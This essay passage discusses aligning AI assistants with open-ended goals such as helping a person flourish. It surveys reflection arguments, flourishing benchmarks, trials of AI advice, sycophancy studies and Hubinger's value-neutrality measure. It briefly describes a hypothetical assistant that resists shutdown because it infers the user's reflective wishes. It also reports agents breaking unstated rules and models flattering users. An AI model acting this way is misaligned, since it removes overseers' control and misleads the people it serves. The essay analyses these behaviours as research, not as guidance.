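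Correcting a false belief is the easy case. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that the usual conditions for good reflection, such as full information, plenty of time and no pressure, are themselves preferences about which preferences should take priority. Not everyone shares them. The brother may trust what he feels while holding a sick child at two in the morning more than what he concludes alone in a quiet study. The paper also cites evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. Choosing the conditions for his reflection therefore partly decides the result.

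Appealing to rationality doesn't remove the choice. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), philosophers disagree about whether rationality applies to the selection of ends, and those who think it does agree on little about which ends it requires. The brother might reach one view of a good life after ten years in a monastery and another after ten years of arguing with philosophers, and nobody has shown that the two views would converge.

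Christiano has accepted much of this. He has said that a person's reflective self might turn out selfish and opposed to the person's present values, and that any particular process of reflection could go wrong. He still thinks reflection is the best mechanism anyone can hope for, because any better way of discovering what people want can become part of the process. This defence is reasonable, but it means that people are still working out what the standard "on reflection" is, so the assistant can't simply look up what it implies.

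The brother might also disagree with his imagined reflective self. A critic objected to Christiano that if an assistant believes its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it might resist when he tries to switch it off. Christiano answered that the user's wish to stay in control is one of the preferences the assistant must respect. But he added that "control" must also mean what the user would mean by it on reflection, so the critic still has some reason to worry. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid the problem in ordinary cases by telling their models to leave decisions about a person's own life to that person as he is now.

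### Seeing that people need help, and giving it

In a 2018 discussion of Christiano's definition of intent alignment, Rohin Shah and Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, argued about how far good motives would help an assistant with all this. Shah thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated AI to realise that it should help people understand their values, and that it should avoid drastic, irreversible actions until they do. Dai agreed that this seemed easy, but said that actually helping people understand their values seemed much harder.

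Dai asked Shah to think of a human as a badly designed AI, with code that nobody understands, confused goals, and a record of safe behaviour only in a narrow range of familiar situations. An assistant that presents a person with strange new options may get meaningless answers, or may change the person's values for the worse while trying to help. To avoid this, it would have to break large questions into small ones that the person can safely consider, and then work out what they would say about the large question. Wanting to help isn't enough for this, because the assistant also needs a good understanding of how people reason. Dai wanted developers to make AI at least as good at philosophical questions as at technical ones. A user could then ask whether a new technology was likely to corrupt them, or whether a moral argument that had moved them was sound or merely persuasive.

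Shah relied more on the people involved. If they agreed that they needed to work out their values, he expected that an AI trying to help them would be good enough. People who no longer had to worry about food, shelter or disease could think for a long time and let the AI do more only as they became surer of what they wanted. If people didn't see the need to work out their values, Shah was very pessimistic about the AI recognizing it for them and helping anyway.

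The brother is a favourable case on Shah's terms, because he has asked for the help and can take a year over it. Dai's worry applies more to a whole society, where new technology may present people with choices faster than they can think them through, and agreeing to slow down would be hard.

Dai also thought there might be true values that don't depend on a person's preferences. If so, a man could describe exactly how he wants his thinking to develop and still be wrong, and an assistant that understood ethics well enough ought to warn him. Christiano doubted that this made a practical difference, because a person can also be wrong about what he wants in the idealised sense. Either way, the assistant can't take the brother's first answer as final.

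### When a group asks to become wiser

"Make us wiser" adds a problem that doesn't arise with the brother, because the principal is a group. Its members may disagree, and the group may have no definite aim even if each member has one.

Suppose three town councillors ask an assistant to help them spend a legacy wisely. Ann ranks a flood wall first, then a library, then apprenticeships. Bashir ranks the library first, then apprenticeships, then the flood wall. Cora ranks apprenticeships first, then the flood wall, then the library. Two of the three prefer the flood wall to the library, two prefer the library to the apprenticeships, and two prefer the apprenticeships to the flood wall. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If the assistant asks them to choose between two projects and then compares the winner with the third, the council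 gets whichever project the assistant leaves until last. If it starts with the wall and the library, the wall wins and then loses to the apprenticeships. If it starts with the library and the apprenticeships, the library wins and then loses to the wall.

Talking may change the rankings. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) proposes that AI should serve people's will, by which it means preferences about the future that result from deliberation and lead people to act on purpose. Preferences that show up only in mindless scrolling don't count. The paper also draws on conflict resolution, where practitioners look for the interests behind people's demands. Ann and Cora might discover that they both mainly fear young families leaving the town, and then look together for ways to keep those families there. Richardson (1994) likewise explores how people could reason together about ends,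 as one person reasons about his own.

But deliberation can also reveal disagreements that politeness had hidden. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* therefore recommends looking for terms on which people with different values could agree to live together, instead of adding up everyone's preferences. For the council, that might mean settling on a fair way to take turns. The assistant can help with that even if the three never agree on what is wise.

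People who want to become wiser may also need some of the wisdom they lack to tell whether they are making progress. People who want to get fitter don't have this problem, because they can read a stopwatch however unfit they are. A council that gives too little thought to the distant future, for example, will use the same poor judgement to assess the assistant's advice about it. If the best advice is to build a wall that the town won't need until 2070, the councillors will consider it bad advice.

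People can judge their own wisdom to some extent. They can often recognise a good consideration that they would never have thought of, and can see in hindsight that they were foolish. Some parts of wisdom also have measurable signs. The assistant could check whether the council's forecasts come true more often than they used to, and whether it admits its mistakes sooner. These are only proxies, because a council could forecast very well and still care about the wrong things. A council might also feel wiser every year because its assistant flattered it.

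### Putting a score on flourishing

An assistant could use somebody else's measure instead of waiting for the brother to settle what he means. The most influential one comes from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose five domains because nearly everybody wants them and values each for its own sake: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. He included a sixth, financial and material stability, as a means of sustaining the others. Survey questions cover, for example, how satisfied people are with life as a whole and how often they worry about monthly expenses. The Global Flourishing Study is using similar questions to follow about 200,000 people in 22 countries.

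VanderWeele's measure captures a great deal that a mood score would miss. If the brother became more cheerful while his marriage fell apart, the relationships questions would probably show it. But none of the questions are specific to his life, so the novel affects his score only through his answers about purpose or happiness. The measure also doesn't show how much purpose he would need to make up for a lonelier year.

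*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) turns VanderWeele's domains into a test for AI models, the Flourishing AI Benchmark. It has 1,229 questions, some with a correct answer and some describing realistic situations. Other language models, acting as experts in each domain, grade the open-ended answers against rubrics. They grade an answer about money on its financial soundness and on any other domain they mark as relevant, such as character. Of the 28 models in the first round, the best scored 72 out of 100, and scores were especially low on faith, character and meaning.

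The overall score is a geometric mean, so one weak domain lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. A model that scored 90 in six domains and 20 in the seventh would average 80, but its geometric mean would be about 73. A model therefore can't easily make up for bad advice about relationships with excellent advice about pensions. The geometric mean also makes the choice of domains matter more. Hilliard and colleagues added the seventh domain, faith and spirituality, whereas VanderWeele himself treats religious community as a route to flourishing, not a component of it. A developer who trained a model for a high score would have a strong reason to improve its answers about faith, even if its users had no interest in the subject.

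The benchmark grades only what models write, so it can't show whether the brother would be better off after a year with the top-scoring model. Hilliard and colleagues also leave out whether a model defers to a human expert when it should, and how well the seven domains apply to other cultures.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, want to measure results for people. They propose six dimensions of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. Each gets a weight $\omega_j$, and the weights add up to 1. If $D_j$ is how well things are going on dimension $j$ and $C$ is the resources an intervention uses, then the return on flourishing is:

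$$\text{RoF} = \frac{\Delta F}{C}, \qquad F = \sum_{j=1}^{6} \omega_j D_j$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the residency would raise the brother's sense of purpose, which belongs to the spiritual dimension, by 3 points, lower his relational well-being by 2, and change nothing else. With equal weights, his flourishing rises by about 0.17. If relationships have a weight of 0.3 and the spiritual dimension 0.15, it falls by 0.15. Whether the formula favors the residency depends on the weights, and he hasn't decided how much his purpose matters compared with his family.

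Ruan and colleagues know that the weights are a problem. They have not calibrated the weights and want the people affected to help set them. They would also reject any intervention that pushed one dimension below an agreed minimum, however good the total. In one of their examples, a company's AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but its workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. They would require a redesign, even though the results would count as a success in an ordinary business case. They also warn that return on flourishing is not ready to serve as an AI's reward function. But elsewhere in the paper they propose adding $F$ to the quantity that AI systems maximise, and giving it almost all the weight once goods become abundant.

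They criticise VanderWeele's measure for relying entirely on what people report about themselves, and they are right that someone may say he isn't lonely while he slowly loses the friends he could call if he fell ill. They also argue that surveys are too slow and expensive for companies adopting AI quickly, and they want indicators that organisations can follow in real time, such as health records and workforce data. These indicators are harder to interpret, since more sick leave can mean that people's health is getting worse or that they finally feel able to stay home. So even well-meaning people who set out to put flourishing first are moving toward whatever they can measure cheaply and soon.

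These scores are more useful as warnings than as targets. If the brother's relationship score falls for three months, his assistant has a good reason to ask about it. But if the assistant starts choosing his evenings to raise the score, it is acting on someone else's answer to a question he has left open.

### Who gets to define it?

That swap is one form of paternalism, which many people fear from any AI that sets out to improve their lives. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) take this fear seriously in *Positive Alignment*, even though they want AI to actively support flourishing and not just avoid harm. They warn that such a system could contain hidden assumptions about the good life, push users toward a narrow set of values, and excuse this as kindness.

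Laukkonen and colleagues propose that users define flourishing for themselves. A user can choose an assistant that just follows instructions, or ask for one that holds him to his longer-term aims, for example by objecting whenever he agrees to work past six. They call this "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets the aims or enforces them. Communities could make such choices too, and many separate bodies would oversee the systems so that no single company or government decided what a good life is.

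This works well for a person who knows his longer-term aims but has trouble living up to them. The brother doesn't know his, so he can't give the assistant a definition of flourishing, but he can still consent to a way of working one out. He might tell the assistant to question him once a month, argue for whichever option he has been neglecting, and give its own opinion only when he asks. Until he reaches a view, the assistant will have to assume something about his aims, because assuming nothing would in practice mean helping him carry on working until eight.

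Influence isn't always an imposition, either. Kanwal and Tran note that schools deliberately teach children to value fairness and self-control, and that health services try to make people want cigarettes less. Few people object to these efforts. It matters more whether the person could have resisted and can still change his mind. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an AI that faithfully pursues a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing his ability to revise it. If the brother chooses the novel, his assistant might fill his calendar with writers and turn down invitations from other parents, each time doing what he asked. After two years he could still drop the novel in principle, but he would have little else to go back to. As a remedy, the paper proposes that people keep real alternatives, understand the consequences, and be able to refuse or leave.

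These conditions make the man's consent more reliable, but the assistant will still have helped to shape him by the time he renews the arrangement after two years. His satisfaction with it therefore doesn't show that he would have chosen it with different help. Before renewing, he would do well to talk it over with his wife, or with a friend who knew him before he had an assistant.

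## Do today's assistants ask the right questions, and do people end up better off?

The optimists' assistant notices what it doesn't know about the brother, asks him about it, and leaves him better off. Researchers have mostly used coding and research tasks, where they can score the result, to test whether assistants ask the right questions. They have also run trials of chatbot advice about health, work and relationships to see whether people end up better off. Developers have since replaced many of the models studied, so the newest ones may do better.

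### Spotting what is missing

Researchers usually test whether a model asks for information it needs by taking a task it can do and hiding part of the instructions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 coding and database tasks. Annotators removed or muddled three to five details in each. One task, for example, was to count "quick pit stops", without defining "quick". The model could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplied a missing detail only if asked about it specifically. A model passed a task if at least one of its three attempts worked.

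| Model | Tasks | Passed with full instructions | Passed when it had to ask | Missing details it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86% | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 35% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 85% | 5% | 36% |
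| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The models could do most of the work when they had full instructions. When details were missing, they often guessed instead of asking, and the guesses were plausible enough that a user might not have noticed them. The two GPT models rarely asked anything. Gemini asked more on the database tasks, but many of its questions were too broad to get an answer.

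The models may be more useful than their pass rates suggest, because missing one detail fails the whole task. If a model has an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four missing details, it will ask about all four in only about 14% of attempts (0.61⁴ ≈ 0.14). Someone who wants help with his life loses less from one missed detail, so the last column is a better guide to how the brother would fare. Even by that measure, no model asked about more than 36% of the missing details in the coding tasks.

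Many of the gaps also couldn't be seen at the start. When Trinh and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, without the database, the share of missing details it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An assistant that gave the brother a long questionnaire on the first day would have the same problem, because it couldn't ask whether he would leave his children for three months until it had found the residency.

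Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *AM-Bench*, including two versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek V4, and one model from another family, GLM-5.3. They ran each model in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its instructions and carry out its actions. They took 48 tasks and made the goal, the background information or the rules either ambiguous or missing. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so they estimated how much answers would have helped. They gave each attempt that included a question the average result that the same system got with full instructions.

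The agents succeeded in 76.5% of attempts with full instructions. When the goal was missing, they succeeded in 12.5%, and answers to the questions they asked would have raised this to an estimated 36.6%. When the goal was stated but had several reasonable readings, they succeeded in 25%, and answers would have raised this only to 31.6%. Answers would therefore have reversed more than a third of the drop in success when the goal was missing, but only about an eighth when it was ambiguous. An agent can start work on an ambiguous request, such as "Help me flourish", without asking anything, which probably makes it less likely to ask.

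The agents did worst on tasks with unstated rules. They completed 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but broke a rule every time, so their success rate was zero. Answers to their questions would have raised it to about 3%. This is a harsh test, since nobody had told them the rules, but a careful new employee might have guessed or at least asked about some of them, such as the restrictions on opening protected files and credentials.

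How often the agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. Agents running in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the attempts with unclear instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Developers can therefore get the same model to ask more questions by changing the harness.

### Good answers to the wrong question

When a coding agent guesses wrong, its code often fails a test, so somebody finds out. A long written report has no such test, which makes research agents a closer match for the brother's assistant. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave research questions to GPT-5.4 and two open research agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, followed by vaguer versions that left out the time period, the exact technical term or the user's preferences about the answer.

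The reports on the vaguer questions covered less of what the original question needed. But for the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, the sources supported the claims about as well as they did in reports on the original questions. A reader would have received a well-sourced report on a slightly different subject, with little to suggest that anything was wrong. The agents often didn't detect that information was missing, and when they did, they often continued without asking for it.

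Their search terms also drew less on the user's question and more on what the models had learned in training. This works well for people who want what most people want, and optimists would call it common sense. People with less common preferences are served less well, and they can't easily tell that the agent has filled gaps in their request with somebody else's preferences.

To make the vague questions realistic, Wen and colleagues had three junior researchers use DR Tulu for two weeks and collected 203 cases in which a researcher rewrote a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information missing from the first. These logs come about as close to the brother's situation as any of the tests, because the researchers were getting clearer about what they wanted by reacting to an attempt. We can't tell from the logs whether they had known the added information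 all along and not thought to mention it, or worked it out only after seeing the answer.

### Asking in everyday use

Tests with hidden details may exaggerate how often the problem comes up in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

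The assistant most often stopped to let the user choose between several approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops. Concrete options suit people who haven't made up their minds. Only 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. When users interrupted the assistant, 5% of the time it was because they had changed their minds.

Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that Claude itself categorized the reasons for stopping. The data also can't include questions that Claude should have asked but didn't, and failing to ask was the main problem in HiL-Bench.

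Models can learn to ask better questions. Given a set of vague instructions, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of them. When the instructions were a mixture of vague and clear, it judged correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small, 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for relevant questions that uncovered missing details. The model asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on coding tasks also helped it with database tasks, and vice versa.

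An assistant can also learn to ask fewer questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask about software tasks did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Its training favoured questions that mattered to the task and that the user could probably answer. Asking more often brought no improvement and sometimes made the results worse, because irrelevant or unusable answers interfered. This fits the value-of-information calculation, in which a question the user can't answer well has no value.

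But in these tests, someone decided what information was missing before the model started. Trinh and colleagues accepted a missing detail only if it had one unambiguous answer. The tests measure how well an assistant recovers details that a person could have stated, and the brother may have no such details to give. Developers also can't train an assistant on his case in the same way, because they have no hidden answer to score its questions against.

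### What happens to people who take the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of personal advice, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models. A control group spent the same time talking to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked both groups what they had done and how they were.

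About 75% of those who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of those who talked about hobbies. More than 60% followed the advice even when the researchers' software rated it as high-stakes. The researchers judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and their filter stopped these from reaching anybody.

The advice didn't make people measurably better off than talking about hobbies did. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, perhaps because thinking about one's problems is less pleasant than talking about a hobby. At the follow-up, the advice group scored 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any lasting difference was small.

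People who had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who hadn't. The difference was just as large among those who had talked about hobbies, so it may have more to do with the sort of person who acts on suggestions than with the advice itself. A company that surveyed only its advice users wouldn't see this comparison and might conclude that its advice works.

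The trial is weaker evidence about the optimists' assistant than its headline suggests. It tested a single conversation, whereas the brother's assistant would keep asking him for a year how things were going. It also had no group that didn't use AI, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation did any good. Finally, the questionnaires measure general well-being, and a man who gave up comfortable evenings to finish a novel might score lower for a while even if he was getting what he asked for.

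Longer trials haven't found much benefit either, though they tested friendliness more than advice. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and personal and others formal and distant. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, so the researchers could see what repeated use added.

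In the first conversation, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had fallen to 4 points by the twentieth. People became more attached to the warm versions but didn't find them more helpful at any stage. They also reported about 6 points more sadness, on another 100-point scale, when conversations ended. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. A developer relying on first-day ratings would have overestimated how much people would like the warm versions a month later.

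*Living with AI Companions* (2026), the longest study, followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year. It reports that people who kept using the service for companionship tended to have lower well-being, partly because they spent less time with other people. But participants weren't randomly assigned to use it, so people who were already becoming unhappy may have turned to it more. Only 439 of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey answered the second. The study corrects statistically for the dropouts, but with so many missing, it is weak evidence about companions and even weaker evidence about an assistant that encourages people to spend time with their families.

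### Does it help if the assistant knows the person?

The brother gave his assistant his calendar and files, and optimists expect it to do better as it learns more about him. Several trials varied how much information the AI had about its users. In the UK trial, some people talked to a version of GPT-4o that had their questionnaire answers and background details. They followed its advice 77.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for people whose chatbot had no information about them, and their well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. They were still no better off than the hobby group. Kirk and colleagues let some of their models remember earlier conversations, and this made no difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful people found them.

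In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. The chatbot either remembered their earlier conversations, had a summary of a long survey about their lives, or knew nothing about them. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed more with repeated use than with personalisation, but their willingness to take advice and share information varied with the kind of personalisation.

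These results suggest that a few facts about a person don't improve advice very much. But a survey summary gives an AI much less information about someone than it could get from a year of observing which evenings he spends with his children. None of the trials gave the AI such detailed knowledge, or let it see whether its suggestions had worked.

### Flattery and the user's own verdict

The brother's assistant needs to find out whether it is helping. Experiments on sycophancy, an AI's habit of agreeing with users and flattering them, show that asking the user, the obvious way to find out, can fail badly.

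*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people became less willing to repair a conflict after discussing it with a flattering model. This may be partly because the model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. People also rated the flattering model's responses as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

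In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks. Some had twelve conversations with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views. Others talked to a neutral version or one that challenged them, and a fourth group used no AI for the study. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

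After each conversation, people rated the flattering version as more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one. But over the three weeks, users of the flattering version became less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They spent as much time with others as before, and their general mood was no worse. They seem to have found other people less satisfying by comparison with a chatbot that understood them without effort.

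In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the flattering one. These people were no more likely than those who chose another version to say their choice gave the most useful advice. They liked it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to.

The experimenters told the model to flatter, so these results don't show how often ordinary assistants do it. Anthropic looked for flattery in conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Flattery was more common on subjects where advice is hard to check. Anthropic then changed its training,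 and the rate for relationship guidance halved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. But the company says that what good guidance is, and how to measure it, are still open questions.

An assistant that flatters a man who wants honest advice isn't doing what he wants, so optimists can fairly call flattery a failure of alignment rather than a flaw in their argument. But even if an assistant sincerely tries to help him and asks whether the last month went well, his answer may mostly reflect whether he felt understood. The assistant could learn from such answers to agree with him more, while believing that it was helping.

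### Conversations that weaken people's own judgement

An assistant can also take over decisions that its user would have wanted to make himself. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To avoid reading private conversations themselves, the researchers had another copy of Claude rate each one for three risks: that the user might come away with false beliefs, hand over a moral judgement to the AI, or let it take an action that should have expressed his own values.

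Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. Most of the brother's requests would fall in the first area, and his sister's would be closer to the second.

These figures count conversations that could have weakened someone's judgement, and most of them may have done no harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user saying later that he regretted what he had done. They found that users had acted on false beliefs in about 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they didn't stand by in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later felt that the words weren't their own.

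They found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a moral judgement at odds with his own values. This offers limited reassurance, because someone who has been talked into a new idea of a good life probably won't notice, though someone who sends a message he dislikes may well. Single conversations are also a poor place to look for a change that takes months.

Users' ratings were again a poor guide. Among conversations that people chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. A model trained to predict which responses people prefer, and designed to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones, also sometimes scored the riskier response higher. Sharma and colleagues accept that people may like to defer on some matters. By their definition, deferring to a good adviser does no harm if the result fits the person's values.

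### Where AI has helped

Most of the studies with better results gave the AI a specific task. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested AI that Google offered to 5,960 adults in the United States through its health app to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions against two versions of an agent that took people through set steps. People who used the agent were more likely to say that they felt prepared, knew what to ask and would use it again. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations judged the agent's to be more thorough and better fitted to the patient than the chatbot's, and about as safe.

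This is encouraging for optimists, because a patient who doesn't know what to ask the doctor is a little like the brother. A well-planned series of steps helped patients more than a chatbot that simply answered questions. But the survey came right after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the appointments went better. The clinicians' view is stronger evidence than the patients' ratings, because the clinicians had no reason to be swayed by a friendly conversation.

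A randomised trial of the app Flourish comes closer to the brother's request. The app uses AI to build on people's strengths before they develop mental health problems. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that it improved well-being in a study that ran over time at several institutions. When researchers asked users about their experience of the app, 58% volunteered that their well-being had improved, and 10% mentioned their social lives. The paper calls this preliminary evidence. The designers had used research on well-being to decide in advance what would help, so users didn't have to define flourishing for themselves first.

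Another design puts more weight on the user's own goals. In *GROW* (2026), students used an AI coach that helped them set goals and checked in afterward. They said it helped most with following through, by giving them reminders, smaller steps and visible progress. When they talked about stress, the conversation usually led back to what they would do next. The study relies on students' own accounts, so it can't show how much more they achieved. It suggests that what people value is returning to a plan, which the single conversation in the UK trial couldn't offer.

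AI advice also compares well with advice from strangers. *When AI Gives Advice*, a pair of 2025 studies with 210 participants, had experts compare AI answers to questions about well-being with the most popular replies on Reddit. The experts ranked the AI's answers higher overall, and higher on warmth and effectiveness. But they judged the advice by reading it, without learning whether it had worked. In the UK trial, three quarters of people followed the advice, and it still made no lasting difference.

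### Which steps of the reply have been tested?

The evidence partly supports the claim that a good assistant asks a question when the answer would change what it does now. Models often fail to ask, especially when they can proceed despite the ambiguity in a request, but they improve with training and in better software. The optimists are probably right that this will get better for people who know what they want but have left something out.

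There is less evidence on caution. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface looked irreversible. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version, so an agent can look careful there without having learned anything about what a family can't undo. The rules that agents broke in AM-Bench suggest that they don't reliably infer unstated limits.

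The reply also depends on more capable assistants being better at all this. In AM-Bench, which is only one set of short tasks, success with full instructions didn't predict success with unclear ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions and the lowest when instructions were unclear. DeepSeek V4 Pro came last with full instructions and first when the goal was missing. Crediting the models for the questions they asked didn't change how they ranked on average.

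None of these studies tested whether questions and answers can turn an unsettled aim into one that serves the person well. Researchers could recruit people who want to live better but can't say how, then have some answer an assistant's questions for a year while others talk to a friend or a counsellor. They would then have to decide who had done better. The participants' own ratings might mostly show who had felt understood, and a standard questionnaire would judge them by a definition of living well that some of them had rejected during the year. The researchers could ask the participants' families and look at what each person had done with the time, but that would be slow and expensive, and people would still argue about the result.

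## Can an assistant be equally willing but less able when a goal is hard to measure?

Suppose that after his year of questions, the brother decides that flourishing, for him, means being close to his children and writing a novel he is proud of. His goal is no longer vague, but it is still hard to measure. An assistant that tries as hard for him as it does for his sister may be much worse at helping him.

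Hubinger illustrated this kind of shortfall in 2020 with the example of Sundar Pichai, whose obedient AI is much better at making money than at improving the world. He had described such an AI earlier, when a reader commenting on his 2019 post *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* asked why anyone who had built aligned AI would still need to worry. Hubinger answered that an AI might try to do what people want without being able to work out for them what that is. If it served some of their values better than others, resources would shift toward the values it served best.

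### Counting ability in bits

Revenue is measured in dollars, but closeness to one's children has no unit, so it is hard to say how much better an AI is at one goal than at the other. Hubinger's solution is to compare ranks, with every plan the assistant could follow sorted from best to worst for a given goal. A quantilizer picks a plan at random from the top fraction $q$ of that ranking. If $q$ is 1/16, it does about as well as someone who draws 16 plans at random and keeps the best.

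To rate an assistant on a goal $U$, we look for the fraction $q^*$ at which a quantilizer would do exactly as well as the assistant does. The assistant's optimization power for that goal, in bits, is:

$$\mathrm{opt}_U = -\log_2 q^*$$

Each extra bit halves the top slice of plans that the assistant's choices come from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant picks revenue plans as well as a quantilizer using the top 1/1,024 of the list, which gives it 10 bits of optimization power for revenue. If it does only as well as a quantilizer using the top 1/16 when it helps the brother, it has 4 bits for flourishing. The sister gets roughly the best of 1,024 random plans, and the brother gets roughly the best of 16.

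Hubinger calls an AI value-neutral if it helps every goal in some set $Y$ about equally. For $Y$ he suggests the values that people might actually want AI to pursue. The test is whether this standard deviation is small:

$$\mathrm{stdev}\{\mathrm{opt}_U : U \in Y\}$$

With 10 bits and 4 bits, the average is 7 and each score is 3 away from it, so the standard deviation is 3. If the assistant had 4 bits for both goals, the standard deviation would be 0 and the assistant would be perfectly neutral, but the brother would be no better off and his sister would be worse off. A new model with 14 bits for revenue and 8 for flourishing would help them both much more, and its standard deviation would still be 3. Neutrality therefore matters for how the brother does compared with his sister, which may affect how much of the world people like him end up controlling, but it doesn't measure how good his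 life will be.

Bits also exaggerate some differences. If the results of plans follow a bell curve, plans in the top 1/16 are on average about 2.0 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and plans in the top 1/1,024 are about 3.4 better. The sister has 2.5 times as many bits as her brother, but her plan is only about 1.7 times as far above average. For some goals, the best plans are hardly better than good ones, so having fewer bits does little harm.

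### Trouble with the measure

The number of bits depends on how much weight each plan has in the list. Hubinger suggests giving more weight to plans that a short computer program could carry out. Under this weighting, a plan for a complicated goal can look more impressive than it is. "Raise revenue" is short, but a full account of what the brother means by being close to his children might run to many pages. A program containing the whole account would be long, so it would count as rare, and the assistant would get extra bits for finding it.

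A commenter pointed out that an assistant equally good at everything could therefore seem unequal, and proposed correcting for the length of the goal's description. Hubinger agreed. Without this correction, an assistant that was worse at helping the brother might get the same score for both siblings. Another commenter was less sure the uncorrected score was wrong. If someone has to write each goal into the AI's code, people can't easily switch it to a different goal, which is arguably a real lack of neutrality.

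Other goals are impossible whatever the plan. The 2019 version of the measure compared how much the AI's help would advance each goal, relative to the AI doing nothing. A commenter noted that this would make every AI look biased, because it could greatly help someone who wants more paperclips but couldn't help someone who wants more perpetual motion machines. Ranking the plans doesn't solve this, because every plan ties for first place when the goal is perpetual motion. Hubinger's 2020 version excludes such goals by including only those for which a quantilizer's expected result always improves as it picks from a smaller top slice of plans.

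That seems reasonable for perpetual motion, or for a man who wants his late father to have been proud of him. Goals that plans can affect only slightly are harder cases. If a teenage daughter has decided to ignore her father this year, he may get much the same result from a brilliant assistant as from a mediocre one, and he can't tell from that result which one he has.

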